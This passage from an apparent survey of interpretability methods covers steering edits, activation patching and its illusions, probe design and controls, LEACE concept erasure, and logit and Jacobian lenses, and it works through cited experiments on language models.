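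The ridge probe's success needs some qualification because the researchers used the intervention loss to choose its penalty. But choosing among a dozen or so penalties can't by itself explain an angle of 26 degrees, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Ridge regression also doesn't simply favour high variance, since the probe gave little weight to the largest principal component, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction.

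Even the better directions left a lot of error. The typical error (the square root of the loss) fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with the intervention-trained direction. Emneby and colleagues do not report the loss after copying the whole state, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error any edit at that site could remove.

### Edits inside and outside the natural range

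A small edit can give a null result even in a well-chosen direction. Researchers often respond by making the edit larger, but a large enough edit may change the output through computations that the feature doesn't normally trigger. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore compare edits with a feature's natural range, meaning the values it has on ordinary inputs.

Che and Li's main example uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a value that measures how active it is. One published latent for Gemma 2 2B tends to be active when a prompt names something the model knows little about. Che and Li added this latent's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the hidden state, at every token from the end of the name to the end of the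 prompt. The model then declined to answer 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities, up from 33%.

They then set the latent to specific values, at the last token of the name only, on 400 new questions.

| Value of the latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

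The natural value added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Comparing this with the 46-point rise from the published steering would be misleading, because that steering edited more tokens. At a single token, the extreme value added 12 points. The size of the edit accounts for the gap between 1.5 and 12, and the additional tokens probably account for most of the gap between 12 and 46.

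All of these questions were about unknown entities, so the latent was often active already. The experiment therefore tests whether adding more of the feature increases abstention, not whether the model relies on the amount normally present.

A related latent for known entities gave a different kind of null result. The model answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" rather than "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs of names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

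The information that produced the gain was therefore present at the site, but the latent didn't carry it. That information may not be familiarity, because the full state also encodes which game the prompt is about, and supplying that may be enough to produce the better answer.

To check that edits within the natural range can work, Che and Li used a direction for refusal. They set it to the average value it takes on prompts that ask the model to refuse, which raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts. This positive control shows that the procedure can detect an effect, but it doesn't establish how small an effect it would detect for the entity latents, which involve a different behaviour and a different token.

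### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li measure what a feature contributes by exchanging its values between paired prompts. In each pair, $c_1$ (here, a question about an unknown entity) tends to produce the behaviour, and $c_0$ (a question about a known one) produces it less often. The feature naturally takes the values $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ on these prompts. Let $Y(c,z)$ be the average behaviour on prompts $c$ with the feature set to $z$, and let $\Delta = Y(c_1,Z_1) - Y(c_0,Z_0)$ be the natural contrast.

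Installation puts the value from $c_1$ into $c_0$ and measures how much of the contrast appears:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0,Z_1) - Y(c_0,Z_0)}{\Delta}.$$

Removal puts the value from $c_0$ into $c_1$ and measures how much of the contrast disappears:

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1,Z_1) - Y(c_1,Z_0)}{\Delta}.$$

Rescue starts with an edit in an earlier layer that weakens both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores only the feature in a later layer, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour after the early edit and $Y_{U+R}$ the behaviour after the restoration, then

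$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{Y_{U+R} - Y_U}{Y(c_1,Z_1) - Y_U}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the feature was the difference between average states for unknown and known entities at layer 15. The model abstained on 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities and 120 of 400 about known ones, a contrast of 179. Installing the feature raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to only 287, a score of 12/179, or 0.07. The next table compares these results with those for Gemma 2 2B and for a set of 147 latents for subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M.

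| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

A removal experiment alone would have suggested that the direction hardly matters in Llama, and an installation experiment alone would have made it look fairly unimportant in Gemma. As with the two components that both signalled "Paris", the results depend on how signals combine. In Llama, this direction may be one of several that can each trigger abstention, or later components may compensate for its removal. In Gemma, abstention may require this direction together with something else.

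Gemma's weak rescue fits this account, because the early edit probably also disturbed whatever else is needed. Llama's weak rescue is harder to explain, since a direction that is enough to cause abstention should also restore it. The raw counts make the conflict look smaller. With the direction set to its natural value for unknown entities, Llama abstained on 280 questions about known entities. With the direction set to that value after the early edit, it abstained on 262 questions about unknown entities. The rescue score is low partly because the early edit alone had only reduced abstention to 249, which left little to restore.

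The small scores make the results for the two latents look more conclusive than they are. With 148 pairs, the interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the latent could carry anywhere from none of the contrast to about a third of it.

### The same value, written in different ways

Two edits can give a feature the same value and still change the hidden state differently. A sparse autoencoder has one direction for reading a latent and another for writing it. For the unknown-entity latent, adding one unit along the writing direction raises the value the autoencoder reads by only 0.28. Without a correction, the edit would be less than a third of the intended size, so Che and Li multiplied their edits by about 3.5.

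The agreement latents' values were set in two ways. The first method adds the requested changes along the latents' writing directions. The second searches for a change to the hidden state that makes the autoencoder compute exactly the requested values. The second method matched the values far more closely, with an average error below 0.0001 compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for the first, but it scored lower on both installation (0.80 compared with 0.95) and rescue (0.56 compared with 0.88). Later layers use the hidden state itself, not the values the autoencoder computes from it, so matching those values exactly does not guarantee that the state resembles a natural one.

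The number of edited sites matters for removal as well as steering. Setting the refusal direction at one layer and token to its average value on prompts that ask for an answer lowered refusals by 6 points. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Some measurements of the hidden states predict how well steering will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between states for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences that went into the average pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states overlapped less along the steering vector.

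Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variance within the two groups. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, meaning how quickly the logit difference between the two answers changed as the steering became stronger.

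To find out why, they simulated states that mixed a known feature direction with many others. The ratio correlated strongly with how well $\mu$ matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). If real models behave similarly, weak steering on a dataset with a low ratio may be due to a poor estimate of the direction rather than the absence of the feature.

The size of the edit is a possible confound, because a longer $\mu$ raises the ratio and also produces a larger edit at the same steering strength unless the researcher rescales it. Braun found that the more steerable datasets had larger differences between states. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement between the individual differences, which does not depend on their length, predicted steerability almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their results are correlations, so some third factor could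 be responsible for both.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead tests whether the model's own output step can already decode the concept from an intermediate state, by applying that step early and measuring how often the correct token ranks first. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the output step couldn't decode and steering didn't affect. Among concepts with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

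Whether an edit works can depend on the layer where it is applied. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". The edit worked at layer 22 of 26 but had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the model, where many researchers steer by default. Yet trained linear probes classified Billa's concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Billa attributes failures at such layers to nonlinear encoding, but that is hard to reconcile with the linear probes' success. It seems more likely that the information lies along directions that the output step does not use.

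A direction can steer a model without being readable by the output step. Jalal-Kamali changed how often a model asked clarifying questions by intervening halfway through its layers, and Billa's own refusal direction worked in the middle of a small Llama model. The readability measure is best suited to concepts that correspond to a single output token.

### Effects that the model never uses

Trying more directions after a null result until one works can produce a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that a patch along a single direction can change the output as intended through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

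A small linear network illustrates the problem. Given an input $x$, its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second is always zero even though it has a weight of 2 in the output.

Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)$, scaled to length 1, changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the third coordinate had carried the new value. But the patch didn't change the third coordinate; it used the variation in the first coordinate to make the second nonzero. The value written along the direction came from a real input, but no input produces the resulting state, so staying within a feature's natural range doesn't guarantee a natural state.

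Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". To give the correct answer, "Mary", the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for a direction carrying this signal in two places at the last token: the residual stream after layer 8, and the inner values of that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP plays no significant part in the task. Some directions inside an MLP don't affect the output, because the matrix that converts its inner values back into the residual stream cancels them. As a test, the researchers removed this disconnected part from the MLP directions and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the attention heads using the signal can't read.

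| Edit | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, while copying only one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and other tests confirmed that the expected attention heads write to it.

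Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered an earlier version of this work in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 version of the work. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion", and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They also object that a direction the model really uses may fail the test. In the tiny network, the obviously correct direction is $(0,0,1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

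That calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the vector brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but they say this makes the discrepancy larger, which is the opposite of what happens here. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)$ also passes after rescaling because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the example can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Wu and colleagues' more general point still holds, because even the correct direction has a disconnected part.

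The edit had a substantial effect even though it flipped only 4% of answers, a result they also argue amounts to finding nothing. It reduced the average logit difference of about 3.3 by 46.7%, or roughly 1.5, which is enough to cut the odds of the right name by a factor of between four and five. They rightly warn that a trivial change can look like a large percentage reduction when two answers are almost tied, but these answers weren't close to tied.

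Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Each direction could change the answer for its own pair, but Wu and colleagues point out that it may only return the answer it was trained to return. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

In a more convincing control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and the search found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights encode nothing learned about names, so finding an effective direction inside an MLP is not enough to show that the trained MLP takes part in the task.

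## Measuring a signal with trained probes

An edit to a hidden state can fail because the later layers don't respond to it. A trained probe doesn't depend on those layers, so it can detect a signal that they don't use. Its score on new examples estimates how much information probes of the same type can extract from the state. But a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the researcher is looking for, and it can miss a signal that a different probe would find.

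### The procedure, step by step

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether a language model was working from a wrong intermediate result. Their prompts were multi-step arithmetic problems with the answer to an earlier step already filled in, sometimes incorrectly.

1. Label the examples. Each of 500 base problems had a correct version and at least one corrupted version. Since both versions ask the same question, a probe can't succeed just by learning which problems are hard.
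2. Choose the states. Goel and colleagues used the state at the last token and, separately, the average over all tokens, at every layer of several Qwen and Llama models.
3. Split the data. Two versions of a problem share almost all their words, so both should go into the training set or both into the test set. The same applies to examples built from one template or about one topic.
4. Fit the probe. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the training labels, often with a penalty on large weights.
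5. Score it on the held-out examples. Goel and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random corrupted example a higher score than a random correct one. Chance is 0.5.

Probes on the best layer of each model scored between 0.985 and 0.997. Keeping all versions of a problem together changed the scores by at most 0.003. Goel and colleagues also trained probes on four types of error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and tested them on a fifth. The scores stayed above 0.91.

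The probe for a 36-layer model was chosen from 74 combinations of layer and averaging method by its cross-validation score. Choosing this way makes little difference when the score is 0.99, but it can matter a lot when the signal is weak, because the best of 74 chance-level scores will usually be above 0.5. Using a separate set of examples to choose the layer avoids the problem.

Before the first layer, the probes at the last token scored exactly 0.5. Goel and colleagues infer from this that the signal comes from computation, not from the identity of the tokens. But the vector at that point holds nothing about earlier tokens, so the score would have been 0.5 either way. Most of the signal appeared after one layer, as one would also expect if attention had only copied the wrong number to the last token. The probe's transfer to unseen types of error is better evidence that it detects something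 more general.

### What accuracy leaves out

If a probe beats chance on a large set of new examples, the state carries some information about the label. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a very flexible probe can appear to extract a property from pure noise, but they suggest this probably happens because the test set is too small. It is harder to decide how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the probe.

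Probe accuracy often fails to separate trained layers from random ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. Probes on the first layer above the word embeddings got 97.8% of the tags right. With random weights in all the layers above the embeddings, they still got 95.7% right. Probes on the embeddings alone got 91.3% right.

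Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorisation. A probe might learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything the model has computed about the sentence (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The tag must stay fixed because, if each occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help on the test set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

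| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one, so it uses its extra capacity mostly to memorise. Making the network much smaller helped, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not.

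A state can have the property even when a probe's selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a score of 74.48% on random tags for a prompt-based probe, although other tests had suggested that this probe contributes little of its own. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because a probe can look up a word's random tag only if the state identifies the word, so the control score depends on the state as well.

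A control task also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. To check for the influence of position, Mehrafarin and Konstas also assigned a random label to each point in the written reasoning and gave that label to every state at that point. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting where in the text a state comes from.

### Description length and learning curves

Voita and Titov measure how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the code, she sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

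$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

Take a balanced yes-or-no property and 1,600 labels, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The numbers are invented.

| Cost in bits per label | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Total bits |
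|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily read state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 450 |
| State that needs more data | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 710 |
| No information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 |

The probes for the first two states end up equally good, so their final scores alone would not show the difference. Each row is a learning curve, and the online code is the area under it. An alternative, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) still lists these as the two standard methods.

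On ELMo's first layer, the online code used about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.56 per random tag, compared with 5.49 bits to send a tag without a probe. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags (0.19 bits compared with 0.33). Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is wrong.

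Probe accuracy is still informative when it is higher for random tags than for real ones. An embedding identifies its word, which fully determines the random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "walk" also depends on the sentence. The embeddings therefore contain more of what is needed for the random task, and accuracy reflects this. Description length reflects how easily a probe can learn the rule. A long description length does not prove that the information is absent, since the rule may just take many examples to learn.

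### Usable bits beyond a baseline

Much of what a probe finds in a hidden state may already be available from the token. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train two probes to measure what the hidden state adds. One receives a baseline $B$, such as the token embedding, with zeros in place of the hidden state. The other receives both $B$ and the hidden state $h$. The difference between their losses estimates conditional usable information, which is how much $h$ improves the probe's predictions when $B$ is already known.

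Suppose $Y$ is a balanced yes-or-no property, so that its entropy is 1 bit. A probe on the token embeddings leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty, and a probe given both the embeddings and the hidden state leaves 0.25. The embeddings provide 0.60 usable bits, and the hidden state adds $0.40-0.25=0.15$. (Most software reports the loss in natural units, which have to be divided by 0.693 to get bits.)

Comparing separate probes on the hidden state and the embeddings could have given the opposite impression. If a probe on the hidden state alone left 0.55 bits of uncertainty, the state would seem to hold 0.15 bits less than the embeddings, even though it contains 0.15 bits that they lack. This can happen when a state keeps information from the context but loses part of the word's identity.

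Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in ELMo. When they subtracted the embeddings' score from each layer's score, their estimate of usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the embeddings already supplied.

The 0.15 bits in the example are an estimate. A trained probe is rarely the best in its class, so each remaining uncertainty tends to be overestimated. The probe with both inputs has more weights to fit, so it may end up further from the best in its class. If so, the hidden state adds more than 0.15 bits. Retraining on shuffled hidden states shows how large a difference the fitting procedure produces on its own.

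### False positives

A strong enough probe can compute a property that the model never computed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had to rule this out for Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model was trained only on lists of moves, without board positions, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

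Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. Since the moves determine the board, a probe could in principle have extracted the moves from the hidden state and computed the position itself. But on a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25.4% of squares, so it evidently couldn't compute the whole position unaided. This baseline doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did on the trained network, because training might also have made the moves easier for a probe to use.

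A probe can also succeed by reading something that tends to accompany the property. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculate how far this can go. Let $Z$ be the property of interest and $W$ another yes-or-no property. Someone who knows only $W$ can predict $Z$ with an AUROC of

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\big|P(W=1\mid Z=1) - P(W=1\mid Z=0)\big|.$$

If $W$ holds in 80% of cases with $Z$ and 20% of cases without it, predicting $Z$ from $W$ alone scores 0.8. A probe for $Z$ could reach that score on states that encode only $W$. Testing the probe separately on examples with the same value of $W$ would reveal this, because its score would fall to 0.5. Similarly, for the arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues, comparison with a baseline probe on the filled-in numbers would show how much the hidden states add.

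### A target described in the wrong terms

Linear probes did much worse on Othello-GPT. Their error never fell below 20%, while on the random network it was about 27%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

The linear probes had apparently learned which squares were occupied but very little about their colour. About 53% of the squares were empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about $53 + 47/2 \approx 76\%$ of the time, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

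Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found the reason in 2023. Othello-GPT plays both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The model stores

$$m = c\,p,$$

which is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to compute $c = m\,p$, which is the matching-signs problem that defeats linear classifiers. The sign of $m$ for a disc that stays black flips with every move, so over a whole game the linear relationship averages out. When Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, which fixes $p$, it became almost perfect.

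*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two sets of labels directly. At the best layer, linear probes got 75.0% of squares right with the labels "black" and "white", and 99.6% with "mine" and "yours". The random-network baseline is less useful here because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is worse than always guessing "empty". Adding the linear probes' directions to the hidden states also changed the model's moves as intended, averaging 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

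The 2022 probes worked correctly. Colour labelled as black or white was close to absent for a linear probe, although the same states contained the information about ownership. A researcher who had tried only linear probes with the obvious labels might have concluded that the model didn't keep track of colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes further experiments with Othello games as support for the view that language models learn the structure of the game.

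### One direction with two features

Better labels don't always help. A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, uses a small text classifier that detects eight features, such as whether a text mentions food or a country. At one hidden layer, linear probes found seven features with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scored 0.487, about chance, but a small nonlinear probe scored 0.987.

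The classifier stores both food and countries along nearly the same direction. If $x$ is a state's coordinate along it, a positive $x$ means that the text mentions food and a negative $x$ means that it doesn't. A value near zero, on either side, means that the text mentions a country. The average of $x$ is about the same with and without a country, so a linear probe can't use $x$ to detect countries. But the square $x^2$ alone predicts them with an AUROC of 0.976.

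Food and countries were statistically independent in the data, so neither was a proxy for the other. Patching along this direction to test for food would also have changed what the state encodes about countries.

### Too little data, or the wrong place to look

A linear probe can miss even a linear signal if it has too few examples. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and a balanced property shifts the state by a distance of 1 in one direction or its opposite. A reader that knew the direction would be right 84.1% of the time. A simple probe estimates the direction from the difference between the two groups' averages. With $n$ training examples, its accuracy is about

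$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4096/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction under the root is the noise that remains in the estimated direction.

| Training examples | Expected accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 84% |

The signal is the same in every row. With 100 training examples and 200 test examples, the result would usually be indistinguishable from chance, because guessing alone gives between 43% and 57% accuracy in 95% of such tests. If the learning curve is still rising at the largest sample, the probe probably needs more data. A flat curve at chance is less conclusive, because it might still rise with more data.

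The states may also come from the wrong token. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the state at the incorrect number would have identified that number even before the first layer, where the last token's vector could not. Averaging over all tokens avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one, but it can dilute a signal present at only one token.

A probe trained on one target can't rule out information about another. Goel and colleagues tested whether their corruption probes could predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong, and the scores were between 0.47 and 0.53. The strength of the corruption signal therefore has little to do with the outcome, but the hidden states may still contain information about it. Showing that they don't would require at least a probe trained on outcomes.

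Barez and colleagues list inferring from low probe accuracy that a property isn't encoded as an inappropriate use of probing. Low accuracy can support a more limited conclusion, that probes of a stated type, trained on a stated amount of data, would probably have found a signal above a stated size. One way to check this is to plant an artificial signal of that size in the hidden states and run the same procedure.

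### Guaranteed absence for linear readers

There is one case in which absence follows from a proof. *LEACE* (2023) shows that linear probes can learn nothing about a property exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the property. "Nothing" here means that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, which includes the usual loss of logistic regression. One half of the proof is short:

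1. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction.
2. A linear probe's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average state.
3. If all groups have the same average state, that prediction is the same constant for all of them. The probe therefore does no better than a constant guess.

In the other direction, if the averages differ, logistic regression can improve on a constant guess by putting a small weight along the difference.

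The theorem leads to a method for erasing a property with the smallest possible change to the states, measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no property, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' average states, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, assumed invertible. The LEACE formula then reduces to

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

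LEACE estimates the property with the weights of the best least-squares probe, then subtracts it along the direction in which the average states with and without the property differ, so that the two averages coincide. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. After 20 rounds on BERT's states, it had removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing part-of-speech information, while LEACE removed 17.

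The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the averages, so a linear probe that fails on those same data provides no new evidence. It covers expected loss, but not every measure of accuracy. Most importantly, it does not cover nonlinear readers. In the BlueDot classifier, the information was still there even though the average states with and without a country were already nearly the same along the shared direction.

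Linear probes can even recover an erased property within subgroups. He and colleagues demonstrate this with chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without, and that one coordinate has these averages after erasure:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | 3 |
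| Collapsed lung | −5 | −2 |

The overall average is −1 both with a tube ($0.2\times 3 - 0.8\times 2$) and without one ($-0.2\times 5$), so a linear probe trained on all patients learns nothing about the tube. But within either diagnosis, the averages with and without a tube differ by 3. He and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings. They also prove that when the two properties are associated, any erasure that removes the linear signal for the tube both overall and within each diagnosis also removes all linear signal for the diagnosis.

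Erasure can also test whether a model uses a property. *LEACE* removed the linear signal for parts of speech at every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This difference is strong evidence that the edit removed something the model needed.

But the edit may have done more than remove information about parts of speech. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss rose above that of a baseline that predicts from token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only its part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies, so some of the damage probably came from disrupting other computations. An unchanged loss wouldn't have shown that the models make no use of parts of speech, because their later layers are nonlinear and could have used information that the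 linear erasure left behind.

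## Reading hidden states with lenses and trained describers

A trained probe detects only what its labels cover, so a researcher has to guess beforehand what a hidden state might encode. Other methods turn the state into words and can reveal things nobody thought to look for. They range from the logit lens, which needs no training, to pairs of language models that learn to describe a hidden state and rebuild it from the description. More training makes the output richer, but a concept may then be missing from the output because of the training, not because the hidden state lacks it.

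### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Billa used the logit lens to test whether steering would work. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an earlier hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The lens works best in late layers. Earlier layers may store a concept along a direction that the output step doesn't use, in which case the concept won't appear in the list, however strongly the state represents it.

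In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change in the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer state of a later token $t'$. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives the size and direction of that change. The researchers average it over all tokens $t$, over all tokens $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts:

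$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens then puts this matrix in place of all the remaining layers,

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's readout matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ its final normalisation. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

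A direction counts as verbalizable if moving the state along it makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce a certain token now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

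Averaging can also hide a feature that the model uses. Suppose a feature raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens won't list the token, even though the feature changes its score in every context.

The lens also can't name concepts that take more than one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers, it lists mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack verbalizable content or hold it in a form the lens can't read.

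### Information outside the lens

A hidden state usually contains only a few strong lens directions at once, so the researchers split each state into two parts. The J-space component is the part that a short list of lens directions (usually at most 25) can reproduce, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The remainder is the part that no short list of tokens captures. It may still be visible to the lens, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the lens directions together may span the whole space.

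To compare the J-space component with the remainder, they built vectors for many concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and tried to change which item it named. Edits along the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for edits along the remainder.

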